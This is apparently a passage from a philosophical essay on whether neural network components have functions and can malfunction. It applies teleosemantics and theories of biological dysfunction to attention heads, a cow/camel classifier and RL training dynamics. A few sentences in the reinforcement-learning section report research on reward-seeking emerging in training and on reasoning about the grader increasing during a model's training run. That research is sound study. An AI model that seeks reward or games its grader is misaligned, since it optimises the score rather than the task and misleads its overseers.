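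Suppose the company makes a hundred copies of the corrupted file. In each copy, the head has never been able to move names. It still meets Sullivan-Bissett's two conditions, because it differs from an ancestor in only one number and that ancestor moved names. This is probably the closest a network comes to Holt-Oram syndrome, in which a small change to inherited information leaves a part defective from the beginning.

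A part that never formed during training is a different case. Suppose engineers train one design, with 144 heads, from ten random starts. Nine of the networks develop a name mover, while the tenth completes the sentences about Mary and John no better than guessing. It is unclear which head in the tenth network would count as its defective name mover. The name movers in the other nine need not be in the same layer. Position within a layer doesn't help either, because the heads in a layer add their outputs together and their order makes no difference. All 144 heads have the same architecture, so a structural condition based on architecture would not exclude any of them.

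A doctor can point to the malformed heart of a patient with Holt-Oram syndrome, but the tenth network may have no corresponding head. In that case, no component has the function of moving names, and none malfunctions. We could still call the network as a whole defective by comparison with what the training program usually produces. If the architecture allowed only one head to receive information about names, however, we would know which head had failed to develop.

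A harder case would be a head in the tenth network that attends to the right name but does not copy it. If its ancestors are its own earlier states, copying is not its function, because none of them copied names either. If its lineage runs through the training program, it might be a malformed name mover with half of the mechanism in place. Weights saved during training could help decide between these descriptions. If the head came to attend to that name because doing so helped with some other task, it may be a sound part of a different circuit that only looks like an unfinished name mover.

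## Whether training selects components for what they do

An attention head's earlier states can give it a selected-effect function only if training is a kind of selection, but training does not look much like selection. Natural selection sorts rival variants, such as the dark and pale moths around Manchester. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights. The program calculates from that one network whether a slightly larger or smaller weight would do better, and moves the weight accordingly, without the two versions ever competing.

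The philosophers Fred Dretske, Nicholas Shea and Justin Garson argue that learning can create new functions within a single lifetime, without reproduction. They disagree about what kind of learning this requires, and a single step of gradient descent shows where they differ.

### One update to the classifier

Suppose the cow and camel classifier starts with a weight of zero on both of its components. Each component outputs +1 for a cue that goes with "cow" and −1 for a cue that goes with "camel". The network then calculates

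p(cow) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁s + w₂b))

where s and b are the outputs of the shape and background components, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. With both weights at zero, every photograph gets a probability of 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69.

Gradient descent changes each weight by the step size times −∂L/∂w, averaged over the thousand photographs. For the shape weight, this average is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.40, because the shape cue agrees with the label in 90% of photographs and disagrees in 10%. For the background weight, it is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.40 and 0.45, and the average loss falls to 0.41.

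### Recruitment and feedback

On Dretske's account, learning connects an internal state to the animal's behaviour because of what the state already indicates, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating it. The update fits this account very well. The background component already responded to sand, and its correlation with the labels produced the push of 0.45.

Dretske's idea fits a real classifier less closely, because the sand detector starts out as a nearly random combination of pixels. Gradient descent changes the weights into and out of the detector at the same time, so there is no finished indicator to recruit. We could still say that each step recruits a slightly better indicator than the last, which seems a reasonable extension of the idea.

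Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) puts more weight on feedback. An output is a "stabilised function" of a system if producing it has systematically contributed to the evolutionary success of such systems, to the system's learned disposition to produce it again, or, if the system is an organism, to its survival. If a child claps more because its parent smiles in response, making the parent smile becomes a function of the clapping. The reward need not have biological value. People learn for points and money, and Shea treats why those things reinforce behaviour as a separate question. A training loss can therefore serve as this feedback, whatever the engineers' reasons for choosing it.

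The first update does not quite meet this condition, because the component's response to sand had no effect on any answer while the background weight was zero. The weight rose because of what the component *would* do if the network used it. The classifier can learn this way because the labels supply the right answer even when the network has never given it, whereas a child learning to clap has to clap before anybody can smile.

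By the second update, the component already influences the answers, and gradient descent starts from the errors that remain. If the component's influence had made the answers worse, the update would have reduced its weight. Instead, the update increases the weight by a further 0.28. The calculation still concerns a hypothetical change, but it now depends on effects the component has actually had, which is much closer to what Shea requires.

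A single update is weak evidence of a function. Shea excludes benefits that come about by accident, and a batch might by chance include several camel photographs with the same watermark. Gradient descent would then strengthen a watermark detector for that one step, and later batches would weaken it again. Shea's definition also concerns the outputs of a whole system, so it applies first to the classifier's answers. To extend it to a component, we have to know what the component contributed to those answers.

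Shea agrees with Millikan that a creature assembled by accident has no functions at first, but allows it to acquire them by learning. One such monkey might reach for grapes, and another might reach just as reliably for a point 15 degrees to the right of any grape. Neither is making a mistake until reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and learning has reinforced the habit. By the same reasoning, no component of an untrained network malfunctions, however bad the network's answers are.

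### Competition between components

Garson keeps more of the comparison with natural selection. In the latest version of the definition, the members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects by using a common resource, as animals do around a drinking pool. Garson added the resource requirement because critics pointed out that rocks in a tumbler also affect one another's chances of lasting.

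The error that training has not yet eliminated is something like a resource that a network's components share. After the first update to the classifier, the push on the shape weight falls from 0.40 to 0.23. It would have fallen only to 0.30 without the background component, which has eliminated some of the error that was making the shape component grow.

This competition is fairly mild. Because the two cues' mistakes are independent, the shape weight eventually settles at about 2.2 with or without the background component, which only slows its growth. Two components that responded identically to sand would compete more directly. The loss would depend only on the sum of their weights, so the more one grew, the less the other's growth would reduce the loss.

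Following a slope to a low point is not enough to give something a function. A ball rolling into a valley does this, and it does not malfunction if it gets stuck on a ledge. The ball does not roll because of anything it does for a larger system, but the background weight rises because the component's response to sand helps the classifier's answers match the labels. Attributing a function to a part is supposed to explain why the part is there by citing this kind of effect.

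Requiring reproduction would not solve the problem of generosity either. Garson mentions an argument that clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection, and an imaginary machine that happens to clone smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. A crystal that fails to split is not defective, even if it belongs to a lineage that spread by splitting.

The lack of rival networks therefore rules out Millikan's direct functions within a single training run, but not functions in general. The training recipes that companies try out do have rivals. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models this competition with a Wright–Fisher population, a standard tool from genetics in which fitter variants tend to supply more of the next generation. The inherited trait is a single number representing how strongly later training introduces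 new demands. Selection of this sort could give a function to an ingredient of a recipe, but we can infer little from it about a particular head, which may turn up in a different place each time someone uses the recipe.

### What language models' components are for

Even if training confers functions, they may be narrow. Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, rewards only predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Suppose many of the texts wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia. A component that raises the probability of "Sydney" after "the capital of Australia is" lowers the loss on those texts. The component works if its function is to track what people write, but fails if its function is to track geography.

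Philosophers have mostly debated this as a question about meaning. According to teleosemantics, a family of theories that includes Millikan's and Neander's, what an internal state is about depends on its function. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) start from a puzzle about someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each word leads only to other words, never to things. Language models seem to be in the same position, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give their internal states the right causal and historical relations to the world.

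*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) reconstructs the argument but rejects this conclusion. A state must correlate with some feature of the world, and a selection process must have favoured it for carrying that information. The strongest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. If the raters prefer accurate answers, a component that tracks facts may be there because it tracks them. Pretraining might have a similar effect, because keeping track of the world helps to predict what people write about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire temporary functions from a prompt, without changing its weights. That is harder to reconcile with the accounts above, since the feedback has no lasting effect once the conversation ends.

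Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) also use teleosemantics in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* to argue that language models have internal representations. They contend that training meets the theory's requirement for a selective, evolution-like process. The most natural interpretation is that a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever lowered the loss.

Othello-GPT learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board or the rules. Researchers trained a separate classifier to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, and its error rate was only 1.7%. Editing those activations can also change the moves the model predicts. A component that tracks a square therefore plausibly exists because tracking the square helped predict moves. Its function concerns the board, even though the training data contained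 only moves.

Othello is an unusually favourable example because the moves completely determine the board, so tracking the board always gives the same results as tracking a complicated pattern in the moves. In geography the results can differ, because how often people write "Sydney" has no effect on which city is Australia's capital. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, concludes that the features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, roughly which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning, the further training that follows, redirects them towards human beliefs. On this view, the "Sydney" component is performing its function at the end of pretraining, even though Sydney is not the capital.

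Cojocariu doubts that selection connects language models to the world at all. Frogs evolved to detect flies because frogs that snapped at shadows went hungry. By contrast, Cojocariu regards a language model's selection history as borrowed, because the model is connected to flies, or to Canberra, only through raters who have interacted with the world themselves.

The point about raters is partly right. Raters reward what seems true to them, so they reward a false answer they believe as much as a true one. But selection can confer functions even when minds do the choosing, as in Garson's examples of sexual selection and the selection of artefacts. Cojocariu's objection therefore limits what a component's function could be, but does not show that it has none. A component could also malfunction even if none of its states are about the world. For example, it could have the function of promoting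 answers that raters like and fail to promote them.

Goldstein and Levinstein attribute meaning to activations, but training changes weights. A new prompt produces an activation that has never existed before, so the activation has no selection history of its own. It could still have a derived function, as the brown color of Millikan's chameleon does, if the weights that produced it have a function that covers new prompts.

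### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more closely than pretraining does, because the model generates its own answers and training scores them. In GRPO, a common method, the model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. These answers are actual variants, and they compete for a limited resource, since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one.

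In the simplest case, the probability pᵢ of an answer changes at each step by

Δpᵢ = η · pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward and η is the step size. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how variants spread. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more complicated version for language models, with noise and with terms that let training on one answer change the probability of another.

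The equation also gives the change in any trait of the answers. If zᵢ is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, multiplying both sides by zᵢ and adding up gives

Δz̄ = η · Cov(r, z)

so the trait becomes more common if it goes along with reward, and less common if it goes along with failure. This is a simple form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. As an invented example, suppose a model sometimes thanks the user before answering a question. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and η is 0.5.

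| Type of answer | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct, with thanks** | 30% | 37.5% |
| **Correct, without thanks** | 20% | 25% |
| **Wrong, with thanks** | 10% | 7.5% |
| **Wrong, without thanks** | 40% | 30% |

Thanking rises from 40% to 45% of answers, although the scoring ignores it. A trait can therefore spread without being what training selected *for*.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small artificial system trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and a separate trait was merely correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, but its frequency could not change if none of the available actions displayed it. Natural selection has the same limitation, since it cannot favour a variant that no organism has. The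 classifier's first update did not have this limitation, because the background weight could grow before the component had influenced any answer.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to explain which training pressures make a trait spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures these pressures so that researchers can test claims they have mostly argued about in words. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one such claim, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning could start out rarer and still dominate if training was varied enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites some evidence from a real model, earlier work in which reasoning about the grader increased over a training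 run of OpenAI's o3.

This work largely supplies the missing selection process for behaviour, but not for components. Natural selection can favour one moth over another because their wings differ. All the answers in a GRPO group come from the same weights, so GRPO can't favour one answer over another because a better attention head produced it.

The answers do differ in which components were active and how strongly. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions and can gain or lose influence through selection. A computation can occur in one answer and not in another, so it can be a variant in a way that a head cannot. If a head's contribution raises the reward in the answers where it is active, training will tend to strengthen it for that reason.

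But the head might be a hitchhiker, like the thanks. Engineers cannot rule this out from the covariance between a trait and the reward, but they could silence the head in versions of the model saved during training and check whether the reward falls. If it does, they have evidence that the head's activity was helping at the time, which a selected-effect function requires.

### When a later stage has a different objective

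A language model usually goes through several stages of training, and a later stage may penalise what an earlier one rewarded. For example, pretraining might produce the "Sydney" component, and fine-tuning might then reward the model for answering "Canberra".

Gradient descent might weaken the component until it does nothing, or convert it so that its activation signals a common mistake and other components use the signal to produce a correction. In either case the component has lost its old function, like the name mover retrained on computer code, and is not malfunctioning. Fine-tuning might instead leave the component alone and build a new one that outweighs it. If an unusual prompt then silences the new component and the model answers "Sydney", the new component has failed and the old one has done what pretraining kept it for.

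Dretske's account leaves unclear which stage of training counts. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, what a state represents depends on the information it carried at the end of its learning period, and a language model has several such periods. Shea's emphasis on recent history favours the latest stage that affected the component. But "recent" has to refer to training rather than the calendar, because a released model's weights don't change and its components don't lose their functions just because a year goes by.

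A component that later training never activates is a harder case. The loss gradient neither strengthens nor weakens it, so it survives by default, not because of what it does. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the shrinkage is 0.01% per step, a weight that gets no other updates keeps about 37% of its value after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. If a component is still at full strength after 50,000 steps, something must be offsetting the decay, and the component's current effects are the obvious candidate. After a short run, weights have barely decayed, so what the component did in pretraining is still the best explanation of why it is there.

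Fine-tuning can give new functions only to features that affected the answers scored during fine-tuning. The claim in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that fine-tuning redirects features towards human beliefs is therefore unlikely to be true of every feature.

Some components may acquire a new function without losing the old one. Garson accepts that different selection processes can give the same part conflicting functions. The brain's reward system, for example, may have evolved to pursue food and sex and then acquired, through learning, the function of pursuing cocaine. Similarly, pretraining might keep an attention head because it copies names, while later training keeps it because it withholds the names of private individuals. If the head copies a private name into an answer, it performs one function and fails at the other. An engineer who says the head malfunctioned would have to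 specify which stage of training sets the standard.

Earlier stages of training also affect what later ones can select. In the example about thanks, the more common type of correct answer gained 7.5 percentage points and the less common one gained 5, although both earned the full reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores such rich-get-richer effects, focusing on what a model carries into reinforcement learning from earlier stages.

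Later training can still have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended beyond the training domains and persisted when people tried to undermine them. The better behaviour could come from converted components, or from new components that outweigh unchanged old ones. In the Australian example, researchers could tell which had happened by silencing whatever fine-tuning added and checking whether the model goes back to "Sydney".

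## Which effect was selected, and failure in unusual conditions

If training selects components for their effects, we still have to ask which effects. The background component of the cow and camel classifier responds to sand and pushes the answer towards "camel", which helps the answer match the label in most training photographs. When a photograph shows a cow on a beach, the component still responds to the sand and pushes the answer towards "camel", but this doesn't help the answer match the label. Whether the component has failed depends on which of these three effects is its function.

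### Selection of and selection for

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, uses a child's toy to distinguish the effects that selection favours from those that merely accompany them. Discs with holes divide the toy into levels, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. When somebody shakes it, the green balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, because they reached the bottom, but selection *for* being small, because size let them through the holes and colour made no difference. In biology, there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. So there was selection for hearts that pump, and hearts that thump were selected only because thumping accompanies pumping.

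Sober had to stipulate that the balls succeed by reaching the bottom. If success meant staying at the top, there would be selection for being large. There would be no selection for a colour under either rule. Natural selection needs no such stipulation, because success is survival and reproduction. In training, success is a lower loss, so the engineers decide what counts as success when they choose the loss and the labels.

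Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that there cannot be selection for only one of two traits that always occur together. To say that there was selection for the heart's pumping and not for its thumping is to say what would have happened if one had occurred without the other. They thought selection for one alone would require either a mind that does the selecting or laws about which traits selection favours. Natural selection has no mind, and they denied that there are such laws, because what helps an animal depends heavily on its circumstances.

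Sober replies that the gravitational force on the Earth also depends on many circumstances, yet there are laws of gravity. The more important reply is that "selection for" a trait only means that the trait caused the success, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that science can discover causes. Biologists could muffle a heart without stopping its pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the noise, and see which change harmed the animal.

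An engineer can test a classifier in a similar way. Suppose the photographs with sand also have larger files, because grainy textures are hard to compress. The background component's output then tracks file size as well as it tracks sand. If the engineer padded every file to the same size and trained the classifier again, the component would end up with the same weight, because the network receives only the pixels. So although training selected a component that tracks file size, it did not select the component because it tracks file size.

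### The frog and the pellet

This test is less helpful when several of a part's effects contributed to its success. The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Where frogs evolved, such things were flies often enough for this to work, but a frog will also snap at a pellet rolled past it. The frog's detector has then made a mistake if its function is to detect flies, but not if its function is to detect small, dark, moving things.

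Fodor argued that selection leaves the function indeterminate. Suppose, for simplicity, that in the frog's habitat all flies, and only flies, were small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the function either way, but if the frog later snaps at a small, dark, moving thing that isn't a fly, whether it has made a mistake depends on which description we choose.

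Sober's distinction answers part of this charge, since two properties can always occur together even when only one of them is a cause. But a problem remains, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an example of Neander's. A change in the shape of their haemoglobin lets some antelopes take up more oxygen. They can then move to higher ground with richer summer pasture, where they become healthier and leave more offspring. There is selection for every effect in this chain. Similarly, the frog's detector got the frog fed by responding to small, dark, moving things, and neither effect is a mere accompaniment like the thumping of the heart.

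The frog isn't broken on either description. Its detector responds to the pellet as healthy detectors always have, and the frog would still catch flies if there were any. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog makes an error, but an error of this kind would not be a malfunction.

### Two answers and the role of Normal conditions

Neander gives the frog's visual system the narrower function, because selection can only favour dispositions that a system has, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. The signal therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing", which is true of the pellet.

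Neander stops short of narrowing the function to the pattern of light on the retina, because the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the object. A healthy visual system can therefore make mistakes in unusual viewing conditions, and a damaged one can make worse mistakes. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

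Millikan looks instead at what uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system has the function of feeding the frog, and in the past it could do so only if there was food where the frog snapped. The signal therefore means that food is present, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

The presence of food is what Millikan calls a Normal condition. Normal conditions are those in which a part performed its function on the past occasions that explain why such parts exist. They need not be common now, or ever have been. Dretske gives the example of some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which point towards magnetic north and so guide the bacteria down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can make them swim upwards and die. Their own magnets are undamaged, but a Normal condition is missing because the local magnetic field no longer points towards the sediment.

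A part can also succeed when a Normal condition is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a bee that sets off for a place where another bee's dance has indicated nectar. The place has no nectar, but the bee happens to find some on the way. It performs its function of collecting nectar, but only by accident. Similarly, a correct answer from a network does not prove that every component worked in its Normal way.

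It is not obvious which conditions belong on the list. Gravity was present whenever a frog caught a fly, but the signal does not mean that there is gravity. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, explains that Millikan relies on the least detailed explanation of past successes, which leaves out constant background conditions. Neander objected that an infected fly or a nearby crow would also have kept a meal from benefiting the frog, so on Millikan's account the signal might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have such a specific function only if it received information about infections and crows. The reply is reasonable, but it brings Millikan closer to Neander because it limits the function to what the frog's eyes can pick up.

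The philosopher Paul Pietroski's imaginary species, the kimu, is more like the classifier than the frog is. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. For Neander the brain state represents red, but for Millikan it represents a place with fewer snorf. Pietroski finds Millikan's answer implausible because the kimu would eagerly run towards a red flag surrounded by snorf.

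A fly is both dark and nutritious, but the red flowers do not make the hill safe. They only happen to be there, just as sand happens to be under camels.

### Why counterfactuals do not choose between causes

Some philosophers have argued that the frog's detector must be for flies because, if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, pointed out that this reasoning proves too much. If flies had not improved frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did, so the same reasoning implies that the detector must be for things that improve fitness.

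Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, notes that the same would then be true of every other detector in nature, and gives a better explanation of what goes wrong. A polar bear's coat is both warm and heavy. It would still have spread if it had been light, but not if it had not been warm. This comparison works because warmth caused the coat's success and weight was a side effect. But if flies had not been dark, or had not been food, frogs with today's detector would probably have died out. Both properties were causes, so we cannot use the comparison to tell which one the detector is for.

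Artiga adds that the argument would make the detector's function depend on facts that are irrelevant to what frogs detect today, such as how fast other animals are. If flies had lacked certain proteins, frogs might have evolved to catch other animals that had them, unless those animals were too fast or poisonous.

Goode and Griffiths accepted several descriptions, each suited to a different science. An ecologist can say that the frog detects flies, and a neuroanatomist that it detects moving black dots. Artiga objects that the function then depends on the interests of whoever describes the frog. Bergman accepts that some representations are indeterminate, and argues by analogy with vagueness that this would not be a disaster for theories that base meaning on function.

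Artiga's own solution is to choose the property that best explains why the others occur together. Being a fly explains why something is small, dark and nutritious, so this solution favours "fly". It is harder to apply to the classifier, because the camel's presence does not explain the sand it is standing on, and the sand explains at most part of why the camel is there.

### What training selected in the classifier

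We can use the cow and camel example to see how much a counterfactual test can establish. The first update already favours the background, and training continues until the network's probabilities match the proportions in the training set.

The shape cue is right 90% of the time, so a cow-like outline is nine times as common among the cows as among the camels. Grass is nineteen times as common among the cows, because the background cue is right 95% of the time. There are equal numbers of cows and camels, and the cues are independent given the label, so we can multiply these ratios:

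odds of "cow" = 9^s × 19^b

As before, s and b are +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". The network's odds are e^(w₁s + w₂b), so the weights that minimise the loss are w₁ = ln 9, about 2.20, and w₂ = ln 19, about 2.94.

The background has the larger weight, so it always determines the classifier's label, even when the cues conflict. For the cow on the beach, the odds of "cow" are 9 to 19, so the probability of "camel" is 0.68.

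The classifier's accuracy is therefore 95% on the training photographs. On a collection where the background cue agrees with the label only 5% of the time, the same unchanged network is 5% accurate, which is far worse than guessing.

The shape component never changes the network's answer. If an engineer silenced it, accuracy on the training set would stay at 95%, but the average loss would rise from 0.12 to 0.20, because the probabilities would be less accurate. Training selected the component for its effect on the loss, so an engineer who checked only the answers would wrongly conclude that it had no function.

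If the engineers had instead collected photographs with half of the cows on sand and half of the camels on grass, the background cue would have agreed with the label 50% of the time. The first push on its weight would have been 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.50) = 0, and the best weight would have been ln 1 = 0. The table shows some cases in between, with the shape cue unchanged.

| Agreement between background and label in training | Background weight | Probability of "cow" for the beach photograph |
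|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| **90%** | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| **80%** | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| **50%** | 0 | 0.90 |

The weight therefore depends on the agreement between ground and label, but not on file size. Training selected the background component for something connected with the ground. Experiments on real shortcut features, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general, often vary the data similarly.

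These results do not determine which effect is the function. The weight would also have stayed at zero if the component had responded to something unrelated to the label. The component's sensitivity to the ground and the ground's agreement with the label both caused the weight to move away from zero, just as the darkness and the nutritional value of flies were both causes of selection.

Retraining with different proportions also does not show which aspect of the sand mattered, since all the sand in the photographs may have been both pale and grainy. Engineers could test this with photographs of brown sand and pale concrete. But they cannot learn from any experiment on the network whether the designers wanted a component that responds to sand.

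On Millikan's account, the rest of the network benefited from the component's output only when that output matched the label. An output of −1 therefore means "camel" and is false on the beach. The Normal condition was also missing from 50 of the thousand training photographs, so Normal conditions are not the same as training conditions. On Neander's account, the output means something like "sandy ground" and is true on the beach, so the component has made no mistake even though the classifier gives the wrong answer.

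The narrower description is usually better for network components. "Responds to sand" distinguishes one of the classifier's components from the other and helps to predict what the classifier will do with a photograph of a beach. "Indicates the label" fits both components, since both helped the classifier's answers match the labels, just as "detects things that improve fitness" fits the detectors of different animals. The narrower description leaves out why responding to sand was useful, so an engineer also needs to know that the ground agreed with the label in 95% of the training photographs.

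### Five verdicts on a failure

When a network gives a bad answer, at least five different things could be true of the component responsible.

1. The part may be impaired. The memory error in GPT-2 small left a name mover head unable to copy names, whatever sentence the model receives and however well the earlier layers work. Of the five cases, only this one is a malfunction.

2. A sound part may be in unusual conditions. Suppose every training photograph was the right way up, and somebody uploads a cow upside down. The shape component outputs −1, as it would for a camel. Training selected it for responding to the outlines of animals, which is what the designers wanted, and it will do so again if the user turns the picture round.

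3. A sound part may have been selected for the wrong effect. The background component responds to the sand under the cow on the beach just as it did throughout training. Responding to sand served the training objective, but it was no part of the intended task. Millikan's account would put this case with the upside-down cow, but the component is sound on either account.

4. The failure may be an unselected side effect. Suppose one attention head makes a language model's answers more accurate and also makes the model more likely to begin by thanking the user. Reinforcement learning strengthens the head because of the accuracy. If the model then cheerfully thanks someone for mentioning a death in the family, the head has still done what training selected it for. Interference between features that share neurons can be a side effect of the same sort.

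5. The part may have no function. Suppose the classifier has a third component whose random starting weights happen to make it output 1 for snow and 0 for everything else, and that its influence on the answer has a starting weight of −3. If no training photograph contains snow, the gradient never changes any of these weights, and without weight decay they stay as they were. For a cow in the snow, with neither grass nor sand in view, the network adds 2.20 and −3 and gives "camel" a probability of 0.69. The snow component caused the mistake, but training never selected it for anything, so there is nothing that it has failed to do.

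## Statistical normality and what a component is supposed to do

All five verdicts depend on what training selected a component for, which engineers often cannot find out. They can much more easily learn what the component usually does, by running the network on many inputs and recording the activations. Boorse bases the standard for malfunction on this kind of information, and Conley lists statistics among the ways to choose the privileged capacity. Much of the software that monitors networks for faults relies on similar records.

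### Boorse's biostatistical theory

Philosophers of medicine usually call a malfunction a dysfunction. Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, quotes Boorse's 1997 definition, which has four parts:

1. The reference class is a group of organisms with the same functional design, namely one age group of one sex of a species.
2. A part's normal function is the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction.
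3. A disease is an internal state that reduces a functional ability below typical efficiency, or a limit that environmental agents place on such an ability.
4. Health is the absence of disease.

The theory needs reference classes because normal abilities vary with age and sex. Five-month-old babies can't walk, but there is nothing wrong with their legs.

Schwartz describes a 70-year-old patient, Mr Smith. The average heart pumps out about 60% of its blood with each beat. After a heart attack, Mr Smith's heart pumped out 50%, which was still in the normal range. It now pumps out 20%, and fluid is leaking into his lungs. On Boorse's account, the heart is dysfunctional because 20% is far below what is typical of men his age.

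A part can be dysfunctional in this sense without doing harm. Boorse notes that many of a person's liver cells can be diseased with no detectable effect. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, argues that a part's failure is a medical disorder only if it harms the person, but agrees that parts can fail harmlessly. The same can happen in a network. If a name mover head in GPT-2 small fails and the backup heads take over, the answers may not change.

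### How far below average

Half of all hearts pump less than the median heart, so "below typical efficiency" can't just mean below average. Boorse says a dysfunctional part must fall "more than a certain distance" below the mean, and accepts that the exact distance is a matter of convention. He sees no special reason to adopt the common statistical practice of treating the middle 95% of a population as normal.

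Schwartz objects that any such cutoff makes dysfunction about equally common in every population, when in fact its frequency varies. More than 30% of the dogs in some breeds have seriously malformed hips, and 16% of people over 85 have Alzheimer's-type dementia. Conversely, we can imagine a population of 20-year-old men whose hearts all pump out between 50% and 70% of the blood they hold at each beat. The lowest 1% or 2% would count as dysfunctional, although none of these men has heart failure.

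Schwartz therefore adds consequences to the theory. Suppose two areas of the brain both lose cells with age. The 30% of people with the fewest cells in the first area have symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but for the second area only the lowest 2% do. Doctors would set the cutoff for dysfunction at 30% for the first area and 2% for the second. A consequence counts only if it significantly reduces an activity that has long been standard in the species.

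The selected-effect account also has difficulty separating sound variants of a trait from defective ones. Schwartz imagines five inherited variants whose bearers can expect 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. Selection favours the second variant over the first, but it also favours the fifth over all the others, so "selected" and "not selected" do not divide the five into sound and defective. By contrast, if one printer produces eight pages a minute and another of the same model produces twelve, we can use the manufacturer's specification to determine whether the slower one is faulty.

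Griffiths and Matthewson defend the selected-effect account in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*. They reply that biological boundaries are often vague, so a theory that leaves them vague describes the facts accurately. They also point out that Schwartz expects natural selection to have acted on most of the long-standing activities, which makes the repaired theory look more like theirs than Boorse's. This seems right, because if consequences can move the line from 2% to 30%, frequency does little to determine where it falls.

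### When everyone has the fault

If a disease stopped every heart from pumping properly, pumping properly would no longer be typical, but the hearts would still be malfunctioning. Neander and Millikan both used cases like this against Boorse. Neander says physiologists describe a part's "normal-proper function", where "normal" means working as it should, however few parts do. Real cases are less extreme, but Griffiths and Matthewson mention that nearly all humans once had body lice, which was unhealthy even then.

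Boorse's definition includes a clause about environmental agents to cover universal infections and poisonings. Schwartz notes that the clause does not explain why a part would keep a function that no part of its type now performs, and that it does not cover Alzheimer's disease or malformed hips, which have no clear environmental cause.

Boorse could instead measure what is typical over a longer period, so that healthy hearts from before the epidemic still count. But function would then depend partly on the past. Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that statistical typicality already implicitly refers to history.

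The choice of reference class causes similar trouble. Most people have osteoarthritis by the age of 80, so their stiff and painful joints count as normal if we compare them only with others their age. Boorse has at times accepted such results and concluded that medicine is wrong about these cases. Boorse divides people by age and sex because normal physiology differs between these groups, but Griffiths and Matthewson call this reasoning circular.

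Osteoarthritis is a common change that comes with age, and so is the loss of the ability to digest milk sugar, which is typical of East Asian adults. But mammals stop making the enzyme after weaning because making it would waste resources, whereas selection never favoured painful joints. The selected-effect account therefore counts only osteoarthritis as a dysfunction, regardless of how common each change is.

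Garson and Piccinini (2014), in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, offer an improved version of Boorse's theory. On their account, a part is dysfunctional if it cannot perform its function at an adequate rate in the situations where performing it typically helps. A cough reflex that goes unused all year is not dysfunctional if it works when something blocks the throat. Griffiths and Matthewson object that the theory still gives no principled way to choose the reference class. Casini (2017), in *Malfunctions and teleology*, rejects statistical accounts altogether, arguing that functions depend on how parts *would* behave in the relevant situations, which statistics about their typical behavior cannot capture.

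### Measuring how unusual an activation is

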